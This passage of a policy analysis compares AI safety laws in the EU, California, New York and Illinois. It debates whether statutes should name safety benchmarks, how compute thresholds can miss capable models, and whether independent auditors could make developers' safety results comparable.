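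| Rules | Name a benchmark? | Require safety results? | Require comparable results? | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but refer to benchmarks in general | Yes, for the regulator | No common test, though they call for standardised methods | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, for the regulator, sometimes with a public summary | No | August 2025, for companies that sign |
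| California SB 53 | No | Yes, public summaries on catastrophic risk | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Largely as in California | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Similar, with independent audits | No | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### Should the law name the tests?

A law requiring every developer to report the same safety benchmarks would directly address the lack of comparable results. The usual objection is that the tests would go out of date before legislators could replace them, and the history of coding benchmarks supports this objection. A law passed in late 2024 might well have named SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned as misleading about eighteen months after releasing it. OpenAI also endorsed SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew its endorsement about five months later. Developers would also have a strong reason to train for any test with legal force.

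The same problem already affects the measures that laws do name. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on the assumption that more pretraining is how AI becomes more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Read literally, the law may not require a report on those models, although Anthropic publishes system cards for them. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it is less likely to exclude them.

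Legislators can avoid part of this by specifying a process for choosing tests instead of a particular test. The EU Act lets the Commission update its thresholds and add benchmarks without a new law. A regulator with a similar power could publish a short list of safety benchmarks each year and drop those that were no longer useful. It could also require developers to describe their own tests at the level of detail set out in voluntary reporting standards such as STREAM.

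The other main proposal is outside auditing, which OpenAI and Anthropic both support in some form. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Kaplan would place auditors inside the companies, where they could test models that outsiders can't reach. Under a perplexity limit, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

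In September 2026 six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes independent audits and that the White House is considering whether to make it binding.

The case for auditors is that many of the results that matter most for safety come from tests that nobody outside the company can see. An auditor could have found out how many questions GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was based on. It could also look for tests that a company ran but didn't report.

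A company with an undemanding framework will easily pass an audit that only checks whether it followed that framework. Results from different tests would also remain hard to compare, and an auditor may hesitate to be harsh on a developer that chose and pays it. A regulator could reduce these problems by assigning the auditors itself and having them run a few common tests at every company. It could change those tests each year without amending the law.
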